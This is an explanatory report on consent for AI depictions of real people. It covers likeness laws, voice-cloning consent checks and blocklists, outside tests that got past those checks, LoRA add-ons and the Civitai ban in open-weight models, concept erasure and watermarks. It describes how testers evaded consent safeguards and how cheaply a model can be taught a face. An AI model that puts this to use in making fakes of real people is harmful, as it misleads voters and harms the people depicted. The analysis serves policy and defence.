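| A dead governor with no known heirs | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |

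With an opt-out list, the person depicted has to do the work and repeat it for each company. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, said rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material, Michigan Public reported. First-time candidates usually lack the agents who help famous actors with this. Rosenberg makes the same objection to OpenAI's treatment of the dead, which left estates to search for abuse and request its removal after the harm had occurred.

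Opt-in consent makes the user responsible for getting permission before making anything. That is reasonable for an advertisement, but it gives the subject a veto over satire and news. Whitlock could allow videos of herself with sandbags and refuse any that mention the flood defenses she failed to repair. A comedian would need her permission to joke about her, and an editor would need it to illustrate a critical story about her record.

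Opt-out and opt-in rules also fail differently when the software doesn't recognize someone. With an opt-out list, a company can check requests against the listed names, and against faces if it collects photos. An opt-in rule has to cover everyone who never registered, which is nearly everyone, but in practice it protects people the software already recognizes and anyone covered by upload limits. Those limits also stop people from animating harmless photos.

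No single default suits everyone who cannot consent. King's estate could speak for him, but nobody has a clear right to speak for figures from the distant past, and strict opt-in would permanently keep them out of educational videos. Living people with advanced dementia are a harder case. Opt-in consent keeps them out of videos, which is safer, while an opt-out list allows depictions of them unless the company accepts a request from a relative or guardian. For a recently dead person, a company could require consent for some years and then allow depictions by default, roughly as several likeness laws do.

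### The laws behind consent

In the United States, the right of publicity comes mostly from state law, and Rosenberg points out that not every state has such a right. Michigan Public reported that in California, heirs own the right to a public figure's likeness for 70 years after death, and Bernice King noted that protection in some states can last up to 100 years. A 70-year term counted from Martin Luther King Jr.'s death in 1968 would end in 2038. These rights mainly restrict commercial use, so they apply more clearly to an advertisement with his face than to an insulting clip posted as a joke. California also requires consent for digital replicas of actors and performers under a bill Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2024.

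Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extended the state's protection of names and likenesses to voices, including simulated ones. It also allows lawsuits against anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to make unauthorized likenesses or voices. That clause probably doesn't cover a general video generator like Veo, because most of what people make with it doesn't involve real people.

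The NO FAKES Act would create a national right to control digital replicas, covering private individuals as well as celebrities. Individuals and companies could be liable for producing or distributing an unauthorized replica, according to *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026). According to Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, a license would have to be in writing and describe the specific intended uses, and could last no more than ten years while the person is alive. A cameo open to everyone for any purpose might not meet these requirements.

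The bill has not become law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Cruz and Blackburn, the bill's sponsor, are both Republicans.

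Denmark has tried to reach a similar result through copyright law. IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have protected everyone from having realistic imitations of their appearance or voice published without their consent, and given performers separate protection for their performances. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, reported that the protection would last for 50 years after death. The draft was supposed to take effect on 1 July 2026, but the government missed that date.

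Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a deepfake bill on 8 October and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Someone had turned one of her own photos into a video in which she appeared to speak. The bill still allows satire, parody and political criticism unless they are misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe accepted that the line would be hard to draw and left it to the courts. On 7 December, more than three weeks before the hoped-for start, Olson (2026) was already writing about a new legal tool for individuals in *Denmark’s unique deepfake law*.

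If an imitation is illegal under Danish law, the person shown can report it to the platform under the Digital Services Act, the EU's rules for handling illegal content online. IP Helpdesk notes that France made it a crime to spread AI-generated images or words of a person without consent unless their artificial nature is obvious or stated, while the American TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only intimate images and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid notice. For an ordinary politician's face, the Danish bill covers only sharing, so a generator could still make the video, and the politician could use the bill only after somebody posted it.

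## Voice cloning and proof of consent

Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to make synthetic speech that sounds like them. It raises the same question of consent as Sora did, but a voice-cloning service normally needs a sample, so the company can ask for proof of consent when the user uploads it. An image generator can draw a famous face from a name alone. Some voice-cloning companies accept a ticked box as proof, while others require the speaker to read aloud a sentence that their software has just generated.

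### Why voices are harder to protect than faces

Qwen3-TTS can copy a voice from three seconds of audio, and longer samples help only up to a point. In *Alania-2*, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of sample length on a Turkish speech model built by their company, PatientDesk AI. The cosine similarity between each clone and another recording of the same speaker rose from 0.56 with five seconds of sample audio to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds, but the model failed on samples of a minute or more. When background noise was only 12 decibels quieter than the speech, the model skipped between 29% and 49% of the words.

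Politicians' voices are easy to clone because their speeches and interviews supply hours of clean audio. If Dana Whitlock, the fictional governor, gives one televised briefing about the flood, anyone who records half a minute of it has enough audio to clone the governor's voice.

Most cloning systems copy the room and the microphone along with the voice, so a clone made from a rally speech tends to sound as if it was recorded at a rally. *HeyGen Voice* (Andreev, Gusev and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from October 2026 that keeps the voice but takes the acoustics from a picture. A user can record on a phone, supply a picture of a podcast studio, and get speech that seems to come from the studio. This helps people who make videos, but it removes one clue that a statement is fake.

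A phone call gives the listener even fewer ways to spot a fake. It has no caption, visible label or replies pointing out the fake, and callers can disguise their numbers. Listeners usually have only their memory of a thirty-second call, whereas they could enlarge a doubtful picture or look for the original. The robocall in Joe Biden's cloned voice reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024).

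### From a ticked box to a live reading

The weakest safeguard is a user's declaration that the speaker has consented. PatientDesk AI relies on one for what it calls instant clones, which are made on the spot from a short sample, and stores the declaration with the voice. This proves that the account holder made a promise, and gives the company grounds to close the account if the promise was false, but it doesn't prove that the speaker consented. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that the user's statement is the only safeguard against misuse.

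A stricter rule requires a recording of the speaker giving consent. For its "personal voice" product, Microsoft requires speakers to state their own name, name the company that will use their recordings, and acknowledge that the company will create a synthetic version of their voice. Similarly, for OpenAI's custom voices, a voice actor must read one of several set phrases, and the customer supplies that recording separately from the voice sample, according to OpenAI's *Text to speech*.

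A spoken statement is harder to obtain than a ticked box, since Whitlock's speeches are unlikely to contain Microsoft's consent sentence with the right names in it. But the recording doesn't show when or how someone made it. Unless the company compares it with the voice sample, it also doesn't show that the same person is speaking in both.

Live readings address both weaknesses. For its professional clones, which it trains on one to five minutes of speech, PatientDesk AI displays a random sentence in the user's browser to be read aloud. The sentence is one of about three million possible combinations and expires after 15 minutes. A speech recognizer checks the words, and a second program checks that the voice matches the uploaded recordings.

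Saygili and colleagues also published error rates for this check, which few companies do. They tested it on recordings from 13 consenting speakers, using 84 pairs from the same person and 2,460 pairs from different people. At a similarity threshold of 0.45, the check rejected 0.5% of the same-person pairs and accepted 0.45% of the different-person pairs, or about 11 pairs. The 0.5% figure is less reliable than it looks, because a single rejection among 84 pairs would be 1.2%. Even if the check had rejected none, the true rate could be as high as about 4% by the Wilson formula. Thirteen people are also a small sample of human voices.

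The voice company ElevenLabs requires a live reading for its professional clones. Its *Create a perfect digital copy of your voice* describes a text that the user must read aloud within 10 seconds. Software compares this reading with the uploaded audio, and a user who fails five times must ask staff to verify the voice. D-ID, which makes talking avatars, also requires the speaker to appear on camera. Its *What is the consent process for creating an Express Avatar* explains that the speaker must read a changing passcode on a webcam, and that the company does not accept uploaded recordings.

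A successful live reading is good evidence that someone who sounds like the sample was recently at a microphone, but weaker evidence that the voice was human rather than synthetic. The error rates for Alania-2 come from real people's recordings, so they don't show how often the check would accept a synthetic reading. The check also can't show what the speaker thought they were agreeing to. A speaker who approves a clone, like someone who made a Sora cameo, hasn't approved what the clone will later be used to say.

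Requiring a live reading excludes some people who have good reasons to clone a voice. ElevenLabs' *Safety* mentions users who have lost the ability to speak because of an accident or illness and want their old voice back. They may have plenty of recordings of it but be unable to read a new sentence aloud, so a company that wants to serve them needs another way to confirm consent, such as verification by staff.

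Speechify, which sells text-to-speech software, used to let developers declare a speaker's consent to voice cloning by sending only the speaker's name and email address. It ended that option on 23 September 2026, according to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, and now requires something close to a live reading. The speaker reads a phrase that works once and soon expires, and Speechify checks both the words and whether the voice matches the sample. The company gave developers less than its usual 12 months' notice because it regarded cloning without a check as a "safety liability". The developer's own app records and submits the reading, so Speechify has less control over the process than a company that records through its own web page. Voices cloned under the old rule still work.

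Small developers now have less reason to skip such a check. In October 2025, *Voice Cloning with Consent*, from the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, proposed a "voice consent gate" and supplied example code for it.

### How a voice blocklist works

A blocklist is a list of people whose voices a service will not clone. ElevenLabs does not disclose the details of its blocklist, No Go Voices, but the usual method would be similarity matching, in which software compares each uploaded sample with recordings of every protected person and refuses to make a clone if any match is too close.

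This check tests whether a sample closely resembles a protected voice, not whether the speaker consented. It would let a fraudster clone an unlisted candidate's voice, and it could stop Whitlock's own staff from cloning hers if she were on the list. The block also applies to products built on the service. Sync's *Why am I getting "The voice may violate ElevenLabs Terms of Service*, a help page for another company's video tool, says that ElevenLabs automatically flags the voices of famous people and that a flagged voice "requires verification".

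ElevenLabs chooses who goes on the list. In early 2024, it set out to protect candidates in presidential and prime-ministerial elections, starting with the United States and Britain. By the US election that November, the list covered "hundreds" of candidates, elected officials, other political figures and celebrities, according to ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024). The company's latest account, *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), gives no number. It describes the people covered as "high-risk individuals", including public officials, candidates and celebrities, and says that the company adds voices in response to its own monitoring, current events, user reports and outside intelligence.

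All of these methods are likely to miss candidates for lesser offices. News and intelligence reports mostly cover prominent people, and user reports usually arrive after someone has made the fake. The US House of Representatives has 435 seats, so two candidates for each would make 870 people, not counting senators, state legislators or singers. A list of "hundreds" could not have covered them all in 2024. A first-time candidate for county commissioner may also have no public recording that the company could use as a reference.

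Adding everyone would produce more false matches, as it does with faces. Suppose a company checked every upload against 500 protected voices, with the 0.45% error rate that Saygili and colleagues found for a single comparison. If the errors were independent, about nine in ten innocent uploads would match at least one protected person (1 − 0.9955⁵⁰⁰). The company would therefore need a much stricter threshold.

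Politicians outside the United States and Britain have been at a disadvantage from the start. To protect them, ElevenLabs has to follow their elections, find out who is standing and collect recordings in their languages. Its *What are No-Go Voices?* says that the company is working to extend the list to other languages and election cycles. In 2026 ElevenLabs signed an agreement with Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, its first with a national election authority. The agreement concerns a voice service for voters, and ElevenLabs doesn't say whether Brazilian candidates are on its list. Contacts with election authorities could still help the company build a fuller list, because they know every candidate's name. A mayoral candidate in a small country where ElevenLabs has no partner is much less likely to be protected.

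OpenAI lets any customer of its developer service create a synthetic voice from a written description, without a reference recording or a consent recording. Its rules forbid using the voice to impersonate anyone. A blocklist that examined only uploaded audio would not check such a voice, though a description reproduces a particular person's voice much less precisely than a recording does.

### Vetted customers

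The strictest option is to let only approved customers clone voices. In June 2024, OpenAI had not decided whether to release its cloning model, Voice Engine, widely (*Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, 2024). OpenAI still restricts custom voices to "eligible customers", who have to go through its sales team. Speechify is less strict and requires manual approval for one of its models. According to its *Platform release notes*, any customer with cloning access can use a cloned voice on Simba 3.0, but Simba 3.2 requires manual approval.

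Vetting identifies the customer to the company and gives that customer something to lose. It doesn't show what the customer's own users will do with the voice or prove that any particular speaker agreed, which is why OpenAI also asks for a consent recording. Vetting also puts people without an organization behind them at a disadvantage. A film studio can talk to a sales team, but a comedian who wants thirty seconds of a governor's voice probably won't reach one.

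Several companies use cruder limits that don't involve judging individual customers. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* restricts cloning to paid plans. In 2024, ElevenLabs required contact and payment details from everyone who used its cloning tools, partly to block accounts linked to fraud. xAI's *Model Capabilities* limits custom voices to the United States, excluding Illinois, possibly because that state has a strict law on biometric data. Payment details help to trace an abuser, and a regional block helps a company avoid legal trouble, but neither shows whether the speaker agreed to be cloned.

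### What outside tests found

In May 2024, two months after its first test of image generators, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested six popular voice cloning tools. It tried to clone the voices of eight politicians: Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Donald Trump, Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer, Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner. The researchers took a sample of about two minutes of each politician's voice from a public video. They then asked every tool for five false statements in each voice, on subjects such as the politician's health, misuse of campaign money and bomb threats at polling stations. That made 40 runs per tool and 240 in all. A run counted as a failure if at least two researchers agreed that the clip could mislead people.

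| Tool, May 2024 | Convincing clone | Blocked | Unconvincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayHT | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Speechify | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Descript | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Veed | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| ElevenLabs | 14 | 25 | 1 |
| All six | 193 | 25 | 22 |

ElevenLabs was the only tool that recognized any of the politicians. Its blocklist stopped all 25 runs for the five from the United States and Britain, but none of the 15 for Macron, von der Leyen and Breton, who were not on it. Fourteen of those 15 runs produced a convincing clone.

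Descript, Invideo AI and Veed required users to upload a specific spoken statement. The researchers got past it, and the final count includes no blocked runs for any of the three tools. Veed's total was lower because its imitations were poor, so a better model with the same check would have done worse in the test. The same was true of DreamStudio's pictures.

The companies' written rules were a poor guide to what their tools would produce. Veed had some of the strictest rules, including a ban on using its synthetic speech for statements about politics, but its tool blocked nothing. Speechify banned deceptive clones made without consent, while PlayHT had no relevant rules, and each produced convincing clones in all 40 attempts.

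The test is limited because the researchers who judged the clips knew whose voices they were supposed to hear and didn't play the clips to ordinary voters. All eight politicians are also very well known, so the results don't directly show how lesser-known candidates would fare. But ElevenLabs missed the president of France, so it probably would not have caught a less famous politician such as a county commissioner.

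*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a March 2025 study by Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, examined consent checks at Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. It concluded that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning. The investigators used existing audio of a colleague. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked only for a ticked box or a similar declaration. According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), these four had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent. Descript asked for a recorded consent statement, but Consumer Reports thought a user could easily get around it. Resemble AI's safeguards were also somewhat better than those of the four companies,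 but not reliable.

ElevenLabs did best in the 2024 test but was among the four weakest in the 2025 test. The difference may come from the voices tested rather than the company becoming less careful. The 2024 test used famous voices, some of which were on ElevenLabs' blocklist, while the 2025 test used the voice of an ordinary employee, whom no blocklist would include. The 2025 result is therefore more relevant to a candidate too obscure for the list.

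Consumer Reports told a Senate subcommittee in May 2025 that many of the services also failed to collect identifying information about the people making clones. In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, accused Speechify of unfair and deceptive practices, objecting that the company didn't check users' identities and let them certify their own right to clone a voice. The group's summary, *Want to clone a voice to run an impersonation scam?* (2026), says a clip of 5 to 60 seconds was enough, and that one person could clone dozens of voices without Speechify stepping in.

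These are one side's allegations against a single company, so they carry less weight than a test of six companies with one method. Speechify switched off its old consent option for developers two months later. That change applies to software that developers build, but the complaint describes how an ordinary user makes a clone, so it's unclear whether Speechify has fixed the problem for everyone. The Brennan Center's 2026 audit also obtained convincing fake audio, but it tested election disinformation, not consent checks.

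### What six companies require

The table gives the most recent rule found for each company. The documentation from Microsoft and OpenAI is undated.

| Company and date | Proof of consent | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, 2026 | Live reading for professional clones; users must have rights to any voice they clone | In March 2025, a ticked box was enough for an ordinary person's voice |
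| Speechify, developer service, September 2026 | A fresh phrase, read aloud and matched to the sample | Clones made under the old rule still work |
| Descript, March 2025 | A recorded consent statement | Testers got past such a statement in 2024 |
| HeyGen, October 2026 | "Verified consent" from the speaker, who can have the voice removed | The company's paper doesn't explain the verification |
| Microsoft, personal voice | A recorded statement naming the speaker and the company | A recording alone can't show that the speaker was present |
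| OpenAI, custom voices | A recorded set phrase and a separate sample; approved customers only | Voices made from a description need no consent recording |

ElevenLabs' two kinds of voice clone differ in quality as well as in how the company checks consent. According to its page *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes*, an instant clone needs one to five minutes of audio and is ready in seconds, while a professional clone needs at least 30 minutes of audio and takes hours. ElevenLabs requires the live reading for professional clones, but the page doesn't mention one for instant clones. The live reading therefore protects people from the closest imitations, but an instant clone may be good enough for a fraudster making a short phone call.

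ElevenLabs tightened its rules on politics during 2024. In April, it banned impersonating candidates "for non-satirical purposes" but allowed political advertising with its written approval. By the November election, it had banned political campaigning altogether and mimicking the voices of candidates and elected officials. Its summary of the new rules mentions no exception for satire. It had also built a classifier to detect political content. Under ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, last updated on 9 October 2026, a failed attempt to break the rules is still a violation. People who believe someone has used their voice without consent can report it, and users can appeal against penalties.

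Enforcing such rules takes staff as well as software. Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) reported that five of the company's 40 employees were then working on content. ElevenLabs has since grown and says it can trace any clip to the account that made it. Tracing helps investigators after a fake appears, but it doesn't prevent voters from hearing a faked phone call.

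### Licensed voices

A company that licenses a voice gets permission directly from the speaker or the speaker's agent, usually for a fee, so it doesn't have to rely on a user's word that the speaker consented. The Consumer Federation of America noted that Speechify's 1,000 ready-made voices include those of Snoop Dogg and Gwyneth Paltrow. A fan who wants to hear an article in a famous voice can choose one of these instead of cloning one.

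The license covers the use of the voice but may not restrict what each user makes it say. Nobody is misled when Paltrow's synthetic voice reads a news article to one listener. But if a user could export a clip of the same voice praising a candidate, the clip would be a fake endorsement even though the voice was properly licensed. To prevent this, the company would have to screen the text, block exports or include a ban on political uses in the license, which a cautious agent would probably insist on.

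ElevenLabs offers a private version of the same idea. *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?* says that users may not make a professional clone of another person's voice, even with consent. The speaker has to create and verify the clone in their own account, and can then share it through a private link. Whitlock could do this and let her press office produce flood warnings in languages she doesn't speak, though the office, as a government body, would first need ElevenLabs' written approval.

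A candidate who proves that a voice is her own can still be barred from using its clone for a mass phone call to voters. ElevenLabs' 2024 rules banned campaigning with its tools, and OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging covers audio as well as text and pictures.

Licensing has the same drawback for satirists as any opt-in rule, since Whitlock has no reason to license her voice to a comedian who wants to mock her.

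## Models that people run themselves

ElevenLabs can require a live reading, and OpenAI can inspect a finished picture, because both companies run their generators on their own servers. People who download an open-weight model run it on their own computers, where no company sees the request or the result. The model retains whatever it learned in training, including famous faces. Any filters are separate programs, which the user can leave switched off.

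*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two releases from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL·E 2 on its servers and blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for download with a license, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images, but users could easily disable the filter. The researchers know of no evidence that people used DALL·E 2 to make sexual fakes of individuals at scale, whereas modified versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making them.

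### The models and their licenses

Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux are the best-known open-weight families of image models. Qwen3-TTS is an open-weight model for speech. For video, Kamachee and colleagues identified ten popular families of open models in October 2025, including Alibaba's Wan 2.x, Tencent's HunyuanVideo, CogVideoX and LTX-Video.

Ten licenses were checked for any mention of one kind of harm to real people, sexual imagery made without consent. The licenses for Stable Video Diffusion, AnimateDiff-Lightning and Stable Virtual Camera had at least a paragraph on it, and those for HunyuanVideo and Nvidia's Cosmos had less. The other five, including the license for Wan 2.x, didn't mention it. The check did not cover fake endorsements or other political uses.

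Even a well-written license does little to restrict how people use a model they run themselves. Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for open-weight models. The maker can't see what people generate and has no user account to close. A license might help in a lawsuit, but only after someone finds out who made the picture.

### Add-on files that teach a model one face

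A downloaded model may never have learned the face of Dana Whitlock, the invented governor. Users can fill such gaps with a small add-on file, usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Much of an image model consists of large grids of numbers. To adjust a grid without retraining it, the user trains two thin grids whose product is the same size as the original, and the software adds that product to the original. A 4,000 by 4,000 grid holds 16 million numbers, while thin grids of 4,000 by 16 and 16 by 4,000 hold 128,000 in total, or 0.8% as many. Anyone with the same base model can load the resulting file.

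Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, report that making such a file can take as few as 20 pictures of the person, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A governor's press office probably publishes enough pictures for this in a week.

The three researchers from the Oxford Internet Institute counted these models on Civitai, a site where users share image generators and add-ons. Between November 2022 and December 2024, users uploaded 34,439 models with the tag "Celebrity", 80% of which were LoRAs. People had downloaded the models 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 times each. The uploads came from 2,804 accounts. About half of the accounts posted one model each, and one account posted 975.

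Few of these files seem to have been related to politics. Of the hundred most downloaded, 46 depicted people from film and television, 25 musicians, 14 performers in sexual content and 13 internet personalities. The remaining two depicted mixed groups. Ninety-seven of the hundred depicted women, and many models on the site had tags or descriptions that suggested sexual use. The "celebrity" tag was also used loosely, since one person with it had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

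The count covers files, not the pictures people made with them, so it can't show how many political fakes came from Civitai. It does show that thousands of hobbyists could produce a working likeness of a chosen person, and they could do the same for a politician.

People without the skill or hardware could pay someone else through Bounties, a Civitai feature that let users offer money for work they wanted done. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) studied 14 months of these requests and found that most were for tools to steer a model, not finished pictures. 86% of requests for deepfakes involved LoRAs, according to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*.

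### Civitai's ban and what followed

Before 2025, Civitai's rules mainly governed what was visible on the site. They prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, but Hawkins and colleagues found no explicit ban on models that could make such pictures once downloaded. Civitai then stopped users from earning money on real people's likenesses and made that material harder to find, as 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

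In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the site cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. The ban covered every likeness, including any intended for a cartoon of a president. On 27 May, the Oxford Internet Institute added a note to *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025) that all of the roughly 35,000 models in the study would be removed from the site.

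Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed their models of real people, and other users copied the models during that time. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July 2025 that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models and that users had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Many had names such as "Test model", so a search for the celebrity would not find them. The deletion figure came from data that two Zurich researchers, Wagner and Cetinić, collected for *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (2026), a study of more than 230,000 models on Civitai.

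It is unclear whether the copies broke Hugging Face's rules. Hawkins and colleagues quote a clause against "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented" and conclude that models of identifiable people probably violate it. 404 Media read the policy a few months later and found nothing that explicitly forbade such models. It also noted that two of the copies depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might want to mock. When journalists sent Hugging Face links to models of celebrities that same month, the company removed some and left others up, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

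By July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 2.9 million models, according to the research group AI Forensics (2026). It also hosted 1.5 million "Spaces", small apps that let visitors run a model in the browser without a graphics card or installing anything. In *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics tested nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces, using an AI-generated picture of a person. Seven undressed the person on request. Only 3% of the Spaces the group audited showed any sign of checking their output.

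Two days after these findings were published, a letter on the website of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) raised them with Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically found Spaces that could make such images, which undercuts any claim that the company has too many apps to check. However, the prototype checks for nudity, so it would not flag a Space that falsely shows a governor on stage with a candidate.

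### Erasing a person from a model

Before publishing a model, its maker can try concept erasure, which alters the model so that it no longer depicts a given person. Most image generators start from random noise and remove a little at each step, so they learn by predicting the noise in a picture. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this to erase Taylor Swift from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

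They made 50 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair showed Swift, and the other showed the same scene, pose and clothes with an invented face. They added noise to the picture of Swift and trained the model to clean it up into the picture of the stranger. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

L = ½ |e(z, caption) − n|² + ½ |e(z, no text) − n|² + |e(z′, text) − e₀(z′, text)|²

Here z is the noisy picture of Swift and z′ is the noisy picture of the stranger. e is the altered model's noise prediction, e₀ is the original model's, and n is the prediction that would turn z into the stranger. The first term pushes the model to draw the stranger when the caption describes the picture of Swift. The second does the same without a caption, because a model can lose the link between a name and a face but still be able to draw the face. The third keeps the model's behavior close to the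 original's on pictures that don't show Swift. In that term, "text" is sometimes the caption and sometimes nothing.

Researchers test whether the erasure worked by generating pictures of the person and running a celebrity-recognition program on them. They also check whether other celebrities are still recognizable and whether overall picture quality has declined. In Xiang and colleagues' test, the program recognized Swift in every picture from the original model and in none from the altered one. A standard measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones changed only slightly, from 14.0 to 13.8.

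Two other papers report the effect on other famous people. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retrained only the part of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that turns the prompt into numbers, until a prompt that mentioned the celebrity gave much the same numbers as one that didn't. *EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered two video models and five people: Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Queen Elizabeth and Taylor Swift. As the model makes the video, the system locates the person in each frame and steers only that region towards something else.

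| Test | Erased people still recognized | Other celebrities recognized, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Farashah and colleagues, one person erased | Under 1% | 89.8% → 89.7% |
| Farashah and colleagues, ten people erased | Under 1% | 89.8% → 82.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, CogVideoX | 8.0% (63.4% before) | 63.4% → 58.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, HunyuanVideo | 19.2% (67.1% before) | 67.1% → 61.5% |

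Erasing one person from the image model did almost no damage, but erasing ten made other people noticeably harder to recognize in its pictures. A rival method in the same test did less of this damage, but 5.2% of its pictures of the erased celebrities were still recognizable. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) explains that the damage occurs because a model uses many of the same features for every face. When an older method erased Bruce Lee, it distorted pictures of Tom Cruise more than twice as much, by the usual measure, as the paper's own method did.

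Recognition rates can also overstate or understate how well a method erases a person. Farashah and colleagues found that some methods scored well partly because the altered model no longer drew any face. Xiang and colleagues thought that none of the eight pictures they looked at resembled Swift, though the program had labeled them as her after erasure.

Ten names is a short list for elections, and none of these tests covered close to the 870 names that the US House alone would need. Like an opt-out list, erasure applies regardless of an image's purpose. It also isn't always permanent, because people can sometimes recover an erased face or teach it to the model again.

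Another weakness of Wang and colleagues' method as a safeguard for open models is that it runs alongside the video model during generation, so a user with the original files could leave it out. Makers have also shown little interest in such safeguards. Of the ten families of video models that Kamachee and colleagues examined, only the documentation for Cosmos discussed safeguards added after the main training.

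### Do refusals matter if open models exist?

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, mainly because many people give up when something takes effort. The argument is that if anyone can download a generator and train it on Whitlock's face, a refusal from ChatGPT does nothing except annoy honest users. Midjourney's David Holz made a similar point in 2024.

Their evidence comes partly from piracy. One study they cite found that legal sales rose by 11% to 14% when search engines removed links to pirated copies, even though determined users could still find the copies. The Grok scandal supports the same view. Software for undressing people in photographs had been available for years, yet users made up to 7,751 sexualized images an hour once they could do it inside a large social network. This suggests that the open tools had not already met the demand.

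Stability AI filtered sexual pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and users complained that the model was poor at nudity and at celebrities. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual images and got 128 results for the 2.x versions, compared with more than 179,000 for the 1.x versions. The filter made the new model less useful for abuse, but people could keep using the old one, so the comparison doesn't show that total abuse fell.

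Civitai's ban suggests that re-uploads replace only some of the models a site removes. 404 Media found 5,000 re-uploaded models, about a tenth of the number deleted, and they were harder to find than the originals. More copies may have circulated privately, but casual users would have had trouble finding those too.

Poor quality is a less dependable obstacle. Some open models draw a celebrity badly from a name alone, as the Flux models did in the *NAMESAKES* test, but an add-on file can correct that. Kamachee and colleagues write that a small fraction of the sexual deepfake videos they saw online looked "entirely indistinguishable" from real footage. A forger also doesn't need the best generator to make a fake that voters will see only briefly on a phone.

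Services have a clearer advantage in traceability. A company with accounts can notice that someone has requested two hundred pictures of governors in one night, close the account and answer a subpoena. Someone who generates the same pictures at home leaves no such record and can often leave off the watermark as well. Refusing a forger's request therefore has a real drawback, because a forger who moves to an open model is harder to catch. A company could in theory learn more by allowing a suspicious request and watching the account, but it would then have made the fake itself.

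How much a refusal achieves depends on who is asking. Suppose a service turns away 1,000 people who want a fake endorsement from Whitlock, and 950 of them give up. The refusals have prevented 95% of the fakes. But if the other 50 people include a fraud ring with an advertising budget, most of the voters who would have seen a fake may see one anyway. Refusals work best against impulsive users, such as a teenager or an angry supporter, and worst against organized groups, which can buy a graphics card and set up their own model in an afternoon.

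The same effort also deters honest people. If ChatGPT refuses a comedian's request, the comedian can download Flux and train an add-on to depict Whitlock, but will probably drop the joke if it only needed one picture for tonight's show.

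## Labels, watermarks and detection

A company can make the picture and mark it as AI-generated instead of refusing the request. The comedian then gets a cartoon of Governor Whitlock and the pupil gets a portrait, without the company having to guess what either of them intends. This protects voters only if the mark is still on the file when it reaches them, and they see the mark and take it into account.

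### Three kinds of mark

A visible mark is a logo or a line of text on the picture. Anyone can read it, and it survives a screenshot, but a user can crop it out or have another generator paint over it. Ahmed reported that Gemini had dropped its visible mark by October 2026 and kept only an invisible one. Someone who sees a Gemini picture without a visible mark therefore gets no warning unless the platform adds one.

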